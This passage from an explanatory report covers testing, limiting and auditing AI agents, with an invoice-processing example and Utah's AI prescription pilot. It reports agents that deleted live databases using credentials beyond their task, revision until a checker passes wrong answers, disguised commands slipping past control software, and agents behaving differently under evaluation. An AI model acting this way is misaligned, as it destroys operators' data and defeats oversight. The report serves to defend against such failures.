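Newer methods remove some of these restrictions. *LEC* (2025) directly controls the average error rate among released cases. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) can limit the average of the worst losses rather than of all losses, which suits work where a few mistakes do far more harm than the rest. Both still assume that pilot cases and later cases are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same mix and their order doesn't matter.

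### A release rule tested on financial questions

In the workflow that Cho and Sun studied, the checking model scores each answer from 0 to 1 and gives feedback, and the answering model can revise its answer in up to ten rounds. Their rule releases the first answer that reaches a minimum score within a maximum number of rounds. If no answer does, the question goes to a person. Combining three minimum scores (0.90, 0.95 and 1.00) with ten round limits gave 30 candidate rules.

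To choose between them, the method assigns each pilot question one of the three scores at random and runs the workflow until an answer reaches that score or the rounds run out. A person grades each answer that passes. That grade counts for every round limit that would have released the same answer, which saves a lot of grading. For each candidate rule, the method then calculates

probability of B or fewer errors in R releases, if the true error rate were at the limit

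where R is the number of graded answers the rule would have released and B is how many of them were wrong. It corrects for the 30 candidates with a procedure called weighted Holm, which is similar to Bonferroni but less severe. Among the approved rules, it picks the one that released the largest share of questions. If it approves none, people handle everything.

The guarantee is that the error rate among released answers stays within the limit, with a chosen level of confidence. Cho and Sun set the limit at 5% and the confidence at 90%. They don't have to assume that the checking model is any good, because a bad one only means that the method approves less automation. They do assume that:

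- pilot questions are independent draws from the same mix as later ones
- both models and their instructions stay the same after the pilot
- the graders' judgement is the right standard

An organisation that rents its models may not control the second of these, since a vendor can update a model without asking.

#### Results

The test used 8,495 questions about company reports that combine text and tables. The answering model, GPT-5.4 mini, got 54% right in the first round and 89% by the tenth, so releasing every answer would have exceeded the 5% limit even after nine revisions.

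| Graded answers | Average share of questions released |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5% |
| 2,000 | 11.5% |
| 3,000 | 17.5% |
| 4,000 | 21.7% |
| 5,000 | 24.2% |

These averages combine two very different outcomes, because the method nearly always released either nothing or only the answers with a perfect score within ten rounds. The perfect-score rule released answers to 25% of the 1,000 questions the researchers had set aside for the final check. The method approved this rule in only three of 30 repetitions with 1,000 graded answers, but in 29 of 30 with 5,000. More grading made it much more likely that there was enough evidence to use the workflow, but didn't improve the workflow itself.

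Three of the 250 released answers were wrong, a measured error rate of 1.2%. By the formula for tests with errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3.1%, which is still within the limit.

The 5% limit took thousands of graded answers largely because 30 rules were considered at once. *CORE-RL* needs only 45 trials without an error at the same confidence. The looser scores passed far more answers, so they took up most of the grading, and a grade at one score generally can't count towards another. An organisation that chose the strict rule in advance could test that rule alone, and would need 45 releases with no errors or 77 with one. At a release rate of 25%, that means running about 180 or 310 questions, which is a good reason to choose one sensible rule before the pilot.

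The margin between the true error rate and the limit matters even more. On 1,676 especially hard questions, the strict rule had a measured error rate of about 1.5%, but the method never approved it under a 5% limit with 800 graded answers. Under a 10% limit, the method approved it in 22 of 30 repetitions.

In a simulation with a 10% limit on the error rate, Cho and Sun found that the method needed 600 graded answers to have a 90% chance of reaching a set level of automation when the true error rate was 5%, and 16,300 when it was 9%. Halving the gap between the true error rate and the limit roughly quadruples the number of graded answers needed. They also prove that choosing more cleverly which answers to grade cannot avoid this increase, so improving the agent may take less work than proving that a borderline one is acceptable.

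Extra attempts can make released answers worse. On the hard questions, 13.5% of the answers that reached a score of 0.90 in the first round were wrong, compared with 24.7% of those that reached it later. An agent that keeps revising until its answer passes a checker may end up passing with a wrong one. The insurer should test its agent with the same number of retries it will have after release.

### What sampling can't show

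#### Rare disasters

Testing can show that an error rate is below 1%, but not that a disaster is nearly impossible. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test aircraft software whose chance of failure on a ten-hour flight has to be about one in a billion. On average, a single copy would run for more than a million years before it failed, and 10,000 copies running at the same time would still take 114 years to produce the first failure.

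Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve this problem, because the common ones show up first and each later one takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from a real debugging experiment and estimated that finding the last bug that mattered would take about 340,000 years.

Invoices are easier to test because they arrive slowly and the agent can work through old ones much faster. Butler and Finelli found that, in theory, a system receiving one input a day could be tested to the same standard in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. But someone also has to check whether each answer is right. To show that a certain mistake affects fewer than one invoice in a million, the insurer would need about three million graded invoices with no such mistake. That is almost 28 years of the agent's work, and grading the invoices at €1.50 each would cost €4.5 million.

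Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from a different direction. They asked what someone with no prior knowledge of a program should expect after watching it run without failure for a time t₀. The chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for a given number of hours without an error has a 50% chance of running as long again without one. The same reasoning applies to cases instead of hours. After 1,000 invoices without an error, there is only about a 10% chance that the next 9,000, a month's work, will also be free of errors.

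Other evidence, such as a simple design or a good record elsewhere, can justify more confidence, but not as much as people tend to think. If a vendor's method has worked for all ten previous customers, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a chance of (10 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or about 92%, that it will work for the next, assuming that customer is like the others.

Testing is still useful under Littlewood and Strigini's argument. In a 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they reject the idea that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can do. A useful test for ordinary office errors is easily achievable. For a rare disaster, it's usually better to remove the agent's ability to cause it. The insurer doesn't need to estimate how often its agent would pay out €1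 million on one invoice, because the payment program won't pay more than €500.

#### Attacks and changed conditions

A random sample of past invoices contains few attacks, and probably none designed for this agent. Taneja and Weber's control software, which blocks forbidden commands before an agent runs them, performed very differently on ordinary instructions and on attacks. When an agent followed ordinary instructions that happened to include forbidden actions, it attempted a forbidden action in 23 cases, and the software stopped all 23. But when Taneja and Weber rewrote commands to disguise them, the software recognised only 52%, averaged across eight techniques. It missed every command that split a download and its execution into separate steps.

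The perfect score was accurate for ordinary use, but it didn't measure how well the agent would withstand deliberate attacks. Hiring people to attack the agent may reveal weaknesses, but their success rate isn't an estimate of how often real attackers, who can keep trying, will succeed.

Test results also stop being valid when the work changes. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical certificates for agents hold only under stated assumptions, which audits don't test. A model update, a new kind of supplier or an edited instruction can each make the test unrepresentative of the work. The insurer should decide in advance which changes require a new test, and rely on audits after release to catch changes nobody noticed.

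#### Mistakes in the grading

An error rate is only as reliable as the grading used to calculate it. Littlewood and Strigini note in their follow-up that cheap computing has made very long tests possible, but that doubts about the test set-up and its answer key then matter more.

Cho and Sun ran into this problem. Their grades came from a benchmark's answer key, which they corrected, rather than from working accountants. They found that the official grading program sometimes mishandled minus signs, units and rounding, so it rejected some correct answers and accepted some wrong ones. They also dropped 377 questions, about 4% of the total, because they couldn't reliably determine the right answer. A company can't drop its unclear cases so easily, and the share dropped here was nearly as large as the 5% error limit.

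Graders also miss errors. Suppose the insurer's graders only glance over the agent's completed forms and catch 60% of the errors, like the reviewer in the earlier calculation. An agent with a true error rate of 2% would appear to have a rate of 1.2%. To show that the true rate was below 2%, the insurer could allow only six detected errors in 1,000 invoices, instead of 12. An agent with a true rate of 1% would then pass about 61% of the time instead of 79%.

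Comparing the agent's forms with the clerks' own avoids most of this problem, but it can't reveal a wrong rule. If everyone has been taught to enter the total without tax, the agent and the clerks will agree on the wrong amount every time.

### The insurer's test result

Suppose the insurer draws 1,000 past invoices at random. It has already chosen the rule for marking invoices as doubtful, so it doesn't have to correct for testing several rules. The agent marks 20 invoices as doubtful. To pass, it can make at most 12 errors on the other 980. The graders find nine, so the agent passes, and the insurer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.6% of completed forms are wrong.

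Three of the nine errors would have got past the payment program, which puts the rate of wrong payments below about 0.8%. Even at that rate, the agent would make about 70 wrong payments a month among the 8,820 invoices it won't always escalate, costing roughly €4,200. Reviewing all those invoices would cost far more, so the insurer can drop prior review without a more precise estimate of the rate.

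The result doesn't show that the agent is as accurate as the clerks, who made wrong payments on 0.25% of invoices. If the agent's true rate is 0.17%, as the insurer expects once people review the doubtful invoices, the insurer would need to grade about 21,000 invoices to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 0.25%. That would take more than two months of work, and the answer wouldn't change the decision.

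## Limits on the agent and audits after release

The test result applies only to the agent the insurer tested, and only to the same work. Before the agent makes any payments without review, the insurer has to limit the damage a mistake can do. Afterwards, regular audits show whether the agent is still as accurate as it was in the test.

### Permissions limited to the task

On 24 April 2026, an AI programming agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. According to its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. The deletion, which nobody had requested, took nine seconds.

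Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete databases. He blames Railway for not offering narrower keys. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He writes that narrower keys existed, but concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which one to choose. Crane wrote his post before he knew whether Railway could recover the data. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway did recover it, but that the business was in chaos for 30 hours.

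The key should have worked only for the job Crane created it for, and the agent shouldn't have been able to find a spare key on the machine. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend replacing long-lived keys with ones that expire when the job is complete, which makes any forgotten copy useless.

An agent also needs its own account. In *Pegasus AI Studio*, a system for running scientific computations, agents act under the identity of the person using them, so the computing facility can trace every action to somebody (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026). But a user's permissions are usually much broader than any one task requires. If the insurer's agent used the head of accounts' login, it could change suppliers' bank details.

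### Why written instructions are weaker

PocketOS had given its agent written safety rules. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database, it quoted a rule against running destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, unless the user asked for them. The agent's explanation isn't reliable evidence of why it acted, but the rule it quoted was narrow. The agent deleted the volume through Railway's programming interface, not git, so a literal reader could argue that the rule didn't apply.

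A written rule covers only what its author thought of, and it works only if the model interprets it correctly and follows it. A malicious document can cause the model to ignore the rule, and a new model version may interpret it differently. As Crane puts it, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing". If the key can't delete volumes, Railway's system refuses any request to delete one, regardless of the agent's reasoning.

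IMDA likewise recommends blocking a tool through access controls instead of telling the agent not to use it. It makes an exception for risks that are hard to define with fixed rules, such as harmful content, where another model may be the best safeguard. Instructions are still worth writing, since an agent that has been told its limits will run into them less often.

*GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026) takes enforcement further by allowing its agent to launch only workflows that people have approved. The agent can choose a workflow and fill in its details, but ordinary software carries out the steps. In a year-long pilot at three clinical sites, an early prototype completed 97.08% of 8,728 runs. The other 255 or so failed because of problems with connections to outside systems. The completion rate doesn't measure accuracy, since a completed run can still produce a wrong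 result.

### Caps on value and volume

The insurer's payment program already refuses any invoice above €500, but this doesn't limit the daily total. Suppose the agent's invoices came to €81,000 on an ordinary day last year and €110,000 on the busiest. The insurer could set a daily cap of €125,000. If a fault then doubled every payment on an ordinary day, the program would stop paying at the cap instead of paying out €162,000.

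With that cap, the agent can approve at most €250,000 during the two days the program holds each payment. This is more than the €25,000 the insurer considers minor but well below the €1 million it considers major. A second cap of perhaps €2,000 a day per supplier would limit what one dishonest supplier could collect. A cap on forms per hour would stop an agent stuck in a loop.

In IMDA's framework, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation before each monthly payroll, limiting the payroll agent's total transfer to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the authorisation and blocks anything outside it. This is tighter than a permanent cap because an unused allowance doesn't carry over to a month when nobody expects a payment.

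Caps shouldn't be too tight. If staff have to lift one at the end of every month, they'll soon do it without looking.

### Logs and escalation

An agent that can edit its own log can erase the evidence of a mistake, by accident or because an attacker told it to. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person approve any request to delete a log. The insurer's payment program should therefore write the log instead of the agent, and keep it in a store where new entries can be added but nobody can change old ones.

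Each entry should include the original invoice, the completed form, the program's decision and the versions of the model and its instructions. If version 7 of the instructions turns out to mishandle credit notes, the insurer can then list every invoice the program processed using that version.

The six agencies also want agents to stop and escalate by default when a situation is uncertain, and want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when a person must approve an action. The insurer's agent can mark an invoice as doubtful, but fixed rules should also send some invoices to a clerk however confident the agent is, such as a supplier's first invoice or any invoice for more than three times that supplier's usual bill.

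If the number of escalations jumps from 180 a month to 600, something about the invoices has probably changed. A fall to 40 could mean that the agent has improved or that it has become overconfident. IMDA adds that the system should refuse an action by default if the person who has to approve it can't be reached.

### Stopping the agent and undoing its work

Another programming agent destroyed a live system on 26 February 2026. The engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform relies on a file that lists what already exists. Grigorev had left this file on his old laptop, so Terraform started creating duplicates of everything.

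Grigorev told the agent to delete the duplicates and meanwhile copied over the missing file. The agent loaded the file, which listed his live course platform, and then ran a command that deletes everything on the list. The command deleted two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

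Fortune (2026) traces the incident to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. The mistake would have been harmless if the live database had been protected against deletion. The database also lacked a backup that the deletion command couldn't reach. Grigorev was there the whole time and could have stopped the agent, but he let the command run because it sounded logical.

Grigorev has since added both controls, and agents no longer run his Terraform commands. Every night, an automatic process also tests his latest backup by building a new database from it and checking that the database can answer a simple query. According to Railway (2026), deletions through its programming interface can now be undone for 48 hours, as deletions on its website already could.

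Before release, the insurer should rehearse stopping the agent and reversing its payments. A clerk who didn't build the system presses the stop button during a busy morning. The button must freeze the payment queue directly, since the agent might not follow an instruction to stop. Staff then delete 50 test payments from the queue, recover another 50 as if the bank had already sent them, and time each step.

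They also need a plan for the invoices that keep arriving while the agent is stopped. If three minutes of a clerk's time costs €1.50, an invoice that costs €6 to process by hand takes 12 minutes, and a day's 450 invoices would take 90 hours. That is about a day's work for a dozen clerks, and the insurer probably no longer has that many to spare. Most invoices aren't due for weeks, so a stop of a few days does little harm. Staff should know this in advance, or they may hesitate to stop the agent.

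### Testing limits by trying to break them

An organisation finds out whether a limit works by attempting the action it forbids. If someone at PocketOS had tried to delete an empty test volume with the web address key, they would have discovered in a minute that the key could delete volumes.

The tester should ask the agent to misbehave and also attempt the same forbidden actions directly, using the agent's credentials. If the agent refuses to open the supplier file, the tester still doesn't know whether the system would have blocked it. ASD's ACSC and its partners also warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluation. A direct attempt avoids this problem because it doesn't involve the model.

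The insurer's tester might try to:

- submit a form for €500.01
- submit the same invoice number twice
- charge an invoice to another supplier's order
- push the day's total over €125,000
- open the supplier file with the reading component's account
- delete a line from the log

Each attempt should fail, leave a record and alert someone. Blocking an attempt without alerting anyone is only a partial success, because an attacker could keep trying other routes.

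Limits on what an agent may reveal need a different test, since information can leak through an ordinary answer. IMDA describes how the consultancy Knovel tested an agent that answers staff questions at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company. Testers logged in to seven accounts with different access rights across four business areas. Over several turns of conversation, they used increasingly indirect questions to approach forbidden subjects, such as a hotel's revenue for a property employee. They then compared the answers with those authorised users received.

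The insurer should repeat these tests on a schedule, because permissions tend to grow. Somebody grants extra access to fix an urgent problem and then forgets to remove it.

### The monthly audit

Caps stop large, sudden losses but miss slow ones. An agent that overpays 4% of invoices by €60 costs the insurer €1,080 a day and never comes near the daily cap. Random audits are the main defence against this sort of fault.

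Suppose the insurer draws 200 of the agent's completed forms at random each month and raises an alarm if five or more are wrong. If the true error rate is 1%, as in the earlier estimate, the sample contains two errors on average, and the insurer gets a false alarm roughly once every 19 months. If the rate rises to 3%, the chance of an alarm is about 72% in any one month and 92% within two months.

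A larger sample makes smaller rises easier to detect:

| Forms checked | Alarm at | False alarm at a 1% error rate | Catches a rise to 2% | Catches a rise to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 errors | 5% | 37% | 72% |
| 400 | 8 errors | 5% | 55% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 16 errors | 5% | 85% | over 99% |

These figures assume that the auditor notices every error. If auditors glance over the agent's forms and catch only 60%, a true error rate of 3% looks like 1.8%, and the chance of an alarm falls from 72% to 29%. Clerks should therefore fill in a second form independently, as they did for the release test. At €6 each, 200 forms cost €1,200 a month, about a tenth of what the insurer saves by dropping prior review.

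Doubling the sample to 400 forms would cost another €1,200 a month. If the error rate rose to 3%, the agent would make about 59 extra wrong payments a month, costing roughly €3,500. The larger sample would let the insurer catch the rise about a third of a month sooner on average, saving around €1,000 each time it happened, so it would pay for itself only if the agent got worse almost every month. An organisation whose errors cost €2,000 each could justify the larger sample even if its agent got worse far less often.

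The insurer can get faster warnings at no extra cost by checking ten forms each working day and raising the alarm as soon as it finds the month's fifth error. This doesn't cause more false alarms, because a month with five or more errors would have triggered an alarm anyway. A fault that spoiled 20% of forms would usually trigger the alarm within three days. The 4% overpayment fault would take about ten working days to trigger it and would have cost about €11,000 by then.

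An alarm means that the insurer should investigate, because the agent may have become worse. Staff hold the payment queue, look for a common cause and check another 400 forms. If that second sample contains eight or more errors, the error rate has almost certainly risen. The insurer pays for this larger sample only after an alarm.

For some errors, the insurer should stop the agent immediately instead of waiting for a count of five. One payment to an account that isn't on file, for example, means that a limit has failed.

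#### How much to check

In *HAIF*, a framework for teams that work with AI, Bara (2026) suggests that teams without past data start by checking 20% of an agent's output. For the insurer, that would be 1,764 forms a month at a cost of about €10,600, which would use up most of the savings. But an office with only 100 cases a month would check just 20, and at a 3% error rate it would have a 46% chance of finding at least one mistake. The number of cases checked matters much more than the percentage, so offices with small workflows need to check a larger share.

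#### Random and targeted checks

Clerks already review the 180 invoices a month that the agent marks as doubtful, but this review does not replace an audit because it misses mistakes in the other invoices. If the agent starts misreading credit notes without marking them as doubtful, the clerks will not see them. The error rate among doubtful invoices is also a poor guide to the rate among the rest, since the agent selects the difficult ones for review.

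Random samples easily miss a fault confined to a few cases. If the agent gets all 20 of one supplier's monthly invoices wrong, a sample of 200 has only about a 37% chance of including any of them. The insurer should therefore add targeted checks, for example of the first few invoices from each new supplier and of any supplier whose monthly total has doubled. It has to count errors from these checks separately, because adding ten of them to the random sample's total would raise an alarm even if the agent hadn't changed.

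### Releasing the agent in stages

ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to begin with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and increase an agent's access and autonomy in phases. Organisations should use continuous evaluation to decide when to widen the agent's scope and when to take autonomy away after a failure. The agencies don't give numerical criteria, so each organisation has to set its own, and should do so before release, while nobody yet depends on the agent.

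GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, introduced programming agents in phases, according to IMDA. In the first phase, only its own staff could use them, on less critical systems and without connections to external tools. During this phase, GovTech built central logging and tested its safeguards with simulated attacks. The second phase gradually adds other agencies and then contractors, and introduces new tool connections a few at a time.

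The insurer could start the agent on invoices up to €100, then raise the limit to €250 and finally €500, spending at least two months at each stage. The agent advances only if it passes two monthly audits without an alarm and nobody has found a way past its limits. An agent with a 1% error rate would pass both audits about 90% of the time, and one with a 3% rate about 8% of the time.

Bara makes autonomy slower to gain than to lose. To move up through four levels, an agent needs at least three, then five, then eight work cycles without serious problems, which would take at least 32 weeks with two-week cycles. A single critical error moves it down immediately, and any team member can demote it without asking permission. Bara acknowledges that the numbers are estimates that nobody has tested in the field, but making demotion easier than promotion is sensible because people who rely on an agent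 tend to find reasons to delay demoting it.

One of Bara's rules is too slow for the insurer. It demotes an agent for an excessive error rate only after two bad cycles in a row. With monthly audits, the rule would nearly eliminate false alarms, but about half the time, an agent whose error rate rose to 3% would still not be demoted after two months.

Bara also demotes an agent when a team no longer has enough people to check its work. The insurer should adopt this rule and treat a missed audit as a failed one. Otherwise, the audits will probably stop during the first busy month while the agent keeps the same autonomy.

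### What to retest after a change

Some changes call for a new test even if every audit so far has gone well. IMDA recommends reviewing riskier changes more thoroughly.

| Change | What is no longer certain | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The error rate, and which invoices the agent marks as doubtful | The full release test and the forbidden actions |
| New tool or permission | How much harm the agent can do | The task's scores, the forbidden actions, and the stop and undo procedures |
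| New data source | The data's sensitivity, and whether the agent meets the rule on private data and untrusted content | The data rating, hidden instructions planted in the new source, and a sample of cases that use it |
| New type of case | Whether the old test cases represent the work | A separate sample of the new type, which clerks handle until the agent passes |

If the insurer buys a company in Poland, for example, clerks should process the Polish invoices until the agent has passed a test on them. With the insurer's 2% error limit, the agent must process 149 invoices without a mistake, or a larger sample with a few mistakes allowed. It can keep processing other invoices meanwhile.

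The audits supply most of the material for retesting a new model. After five months, the insurer has 1,000 randomly chosen invoices with forms that clerks completed independently. It should add about 20 invoices that the old model marked as doubtful, since the new model may handle them differently. The new model can process all the invoices overnight, and the insurer can apply the same pass mark and exclusions as before.

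IMDA suggests a lighter review for small changes to an agent's instructions. This is reasonable only if the review includes running the agent, because a small change in wording can have unexpected effects. The insurer can run the old and new instructions on the same 1,000 invoices and have a program compare the forms. If only 12 differ, a clerk can check those in a couple of hours.

Unannounced changes are the hardest to deal with. The insurer's contract should require the model's vendor to keep the version fixed and give notice before replacing it. As a backup, the insurer can run the same 50 old invoices through the agent every morning and compare the results with the previous day's. An occasional difference is normal, but if eight forms change overnight, the vendor has probably changed something, and clerks should review that day's invoices before the program pays them.

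## Evidence accepted in medicine, law, finance and drug manufacture

The insurer now has a data rating, a test result, a set of limits and an audit plan, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether together they justify dropping prior review. An assurance case combines them into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Railways, nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have used such documents, usually called "safety cases", for decades.

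### An assurance case for the invoices

An assurance case starts with a main claim, which must be specific enough to be proved false. "The agent is safe" is too vague. The insurer could claim that its agent can process invoices of up to €500 from existing suppliers without prior review, and that wrong payments will cost less than €5,000 in a normal month. Smaller claims, each with its own evidence, support the main one.

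| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sees little sensitive data | List of everything its login can open, and the rule that diverts health providers' invoices | Access to another mailbox |
| A wrong payment does little harm | 300 wrong payments last year, with €2,700 never recovered | Wrong payments that nobody noticed |
| No law requires a person to approve payments | Written legal advice, and a design that sends refusals to clerks | Using the agent to score suppliers |
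| Errors are rare | Nine errors in 980 completed test forms | A new model or a different mix of invoices |
| The limits work | A record of failed attempts at each forbidden action | Permissions added since the test |
| Staff would notice a decline | 200 randomly chosen forms checked each month | A missed audit |

The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence is enough. The insurer's argument is mostly a cost comparison. The highest error rate consistent with the test result would cost about €4,200 a month, far less than reviewing the invoices.

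The case also needs a named owner, such as the head of accounts, who signs it and withdraws it if the evidence no longer holds. Somebody independent of the owner should look for weaknesses in it. An internal auditor might notice that last year's 300 wrong payments include only the ones that were discovered. If suppliers kept another 500 overpayments, the real loss was much larger than €2,700. The auditor could recheck a few hundred of last year's payments to look for errors that nobody caught.

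People can easily write an assurance case to justify a decision they have already made. An RAF Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway". The last column of the insurer's table helps a little because the owner has to write down what would prove each claim wrong.

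### Utah's prescription pilot

In Utah, an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions. This work is sensitive because it involves health data and a wrong renewal can injure someone. It is still worth studying because the state has published a plan for moving from full review to very little, along with some of the evidence.

State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Utah can waive some of its own rules for a trial, and it announced one with Doctronic on 6 January. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the document is titled a draft, the parties had signed it the previous October.

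A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The system checks the prescription against pharmacy records, asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health, and applies clinical guidelines. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a doctor. It covers about 190 medicines but can't start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. Pharmacists can send any of its renewals to a Doctronic doctor.

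The agent can take only a fairly small set of actions, and its escalation rules are sensible. But letting an agent approve routine requests by itself works best when the organisation bears the consequences of a wrongful approval, and here the patient bears them. The list includes blood thinners, which the chair of Utah's medical licensing board told the Associated Press can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

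#### 250 patients or 250 per drug class

The agreement sets out three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Published accounts differ on what the figure of 250 refers to. Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) and a Stanford summary of a medical journal commentary, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), both describe 250 patients. Deseret News (2026), however, reports that the system must refill at least 250 prescriptions in each of nine drug classes before it can leave the first phase. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) also gives a separate count for each group of medicines.

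In the signed text, the parties originally agreed on 250 patients across the whole system, whatever medicines they take. The state may have tightened the rule since then. The director of its AI office can amend the plan in writing, and the agreement's drug list sorts medicines into nine classes.

The first phase has lasted longer than expected for 250 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that it was still running seven months after the launch. The 2,317 requests made by the end of September probably came from far more than 250 people. The state may also have wanted more evidence before moving on.

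A separate count for each class would give much better evidence about the riskier drugs, because the first 250 patients overall could include 120 who take blood pressure tablets and only three who take blood thinners. But it would be slow. The AI completed fewer than 600 requests in the first nine months, so if only those count, at most two of the nine classes can have reached 250.

#### What happens after the first phase

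Prior review ends in the second phase. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will then check a 10% sample, but the agreement requires doctors to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it has gone out. This is a good intermediate step because it measures how the system performs alone and still finds nearly every mistake a doctor would recognise, although a patient could take the wrong medicine before the doctor reviews the renewal.

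The third phase could involve very little checking. Fewer than 600 completed requests in nine months averages under 67 a month, so a 10% sample would contain at most about seven. If 3% of renewals were wrong, a sample of seven would have only about a 19% chance of including a mistake. The state could fix this by setting a minimum, such as having doctors review 100 renewals a month, or all of them if there are fewer than 100.

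The agreement also doesn't specify what results would let Doctronic advance. It only lists what the company must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI and how often patients ask for a person. The state can cancel the trial at any time, which is a real safeguard. But officials will have to decide whether an agreement rate is good enough after they have seen it, under pressure from a company that wants to expand.

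No renewal appears to have gone out yet without a doctor's approval. In July, Perrone reported that doctors reviewed every order and that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Doctors were still approving renewals when Fierce Healthcare interviewed the company later in the summer, and Nonalgorithmic's article of 19 November mentions no move to the second phase. The published evidence from what Utah announced as a trial of "autonomous AI" is therefore about an AI whose work is checked by a doctor.

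#### The results so far

In May the state released results from the first five months. For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 720 and escalated the other 280. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, or about 655. They wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the remaining 65, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor then reviewed those 65. In the end, at least one doctor was satisfied with 97% of the recommended renewals, which leaves about 22 per 1,000 requests where neither doctor was satisfied.

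Doctors also considered 31% of the AI's escalations overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That would reduce the doctors' work, but the earlier agreement rates would no longer apply because the system would have changed. The state's AI office sensibly accepted the overcaution, calling it "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

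Doctronic's own physicians did the grading. They may well have been honest and careful, but they worked for a company that needed good results to expand.

The 97% figure is also biased upward. Only renewals that the first doctor had questioned went to a second one, so the second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A second doctor might have questioned some of the 655 approved renewals. A fairer test would have two doctors judge every case separately.

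Agreement doesn't measure accuracy, because the doctors judged whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a new medicine, the doctor could see a record with no sign of a problem. Doctronic could test its reviewers by planting some unsafe renewals among the real ones. A few of the planted renewals could leave out an important question.

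Even a first phase with no errors would prove fairly little, because after 250 clean cases the true error rate could still be nearly 1.2%, or about 12 wrong renewals in every 1,000. Twelve wrong payments would cost the insurer about €720, whereas 12 wrong renewals could all be harmless or could include one that puts someone in hospital. Another 1,000 clean cases in the second phase would lower that upper limit to about 0.24%, provided the cases were independent and the system hadn't changed.

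On 22 October the Utah public radio station KUER published figures obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September, and both reviewing doctors disagreed with it on 13 renewals with safety concerns. If those 13 were among the completed requests, the rate of such disagreements was at least 2%, roughly consistent with the 3% left over in May.

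The completion rate, about 26% at most, is harder to reconcile with the earlier results, in which the AI recommended renewing 72% of requests. The October figure may include requests that never reached the medical questions, for example because the patient couldn't prove their identity or wanted a medicine that wasn't on the list. Readers need both denominators to know how much of the work the AI can do.

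About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. But doctors approved all of those renewals, so the absence of serious incidents doesn't show what the AI would have done without their review. Outside testers also found possible weaknesses when they deliberately tried to misuse the system.

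#### The medical board's objection

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that every refill requires a doctor to reassess the patient, and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed doctor approved every renewal. It also said several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and invited the board to examine the agreement and escalation rates.

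That answers the concern about patients in the first phase, but the board had objected to automating the decision, and the first phase exists to prepare for that. A better answer would have stated what evidence would persuade the state to remove the doctors and what would persuade it to stop. The two sides have since set up a joint working group, according to Fierce Healthcare.

#### What the system can't see

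The most serious weakness may be missing information. Pharmacy records show that a patient collected blood pressure tablets in March, but not that their kidneys have since begun to fail. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) lists recent laboratory results, new diagnoses and hospital discharge notes among the information that a full health record might contain but pharmacy records don't.

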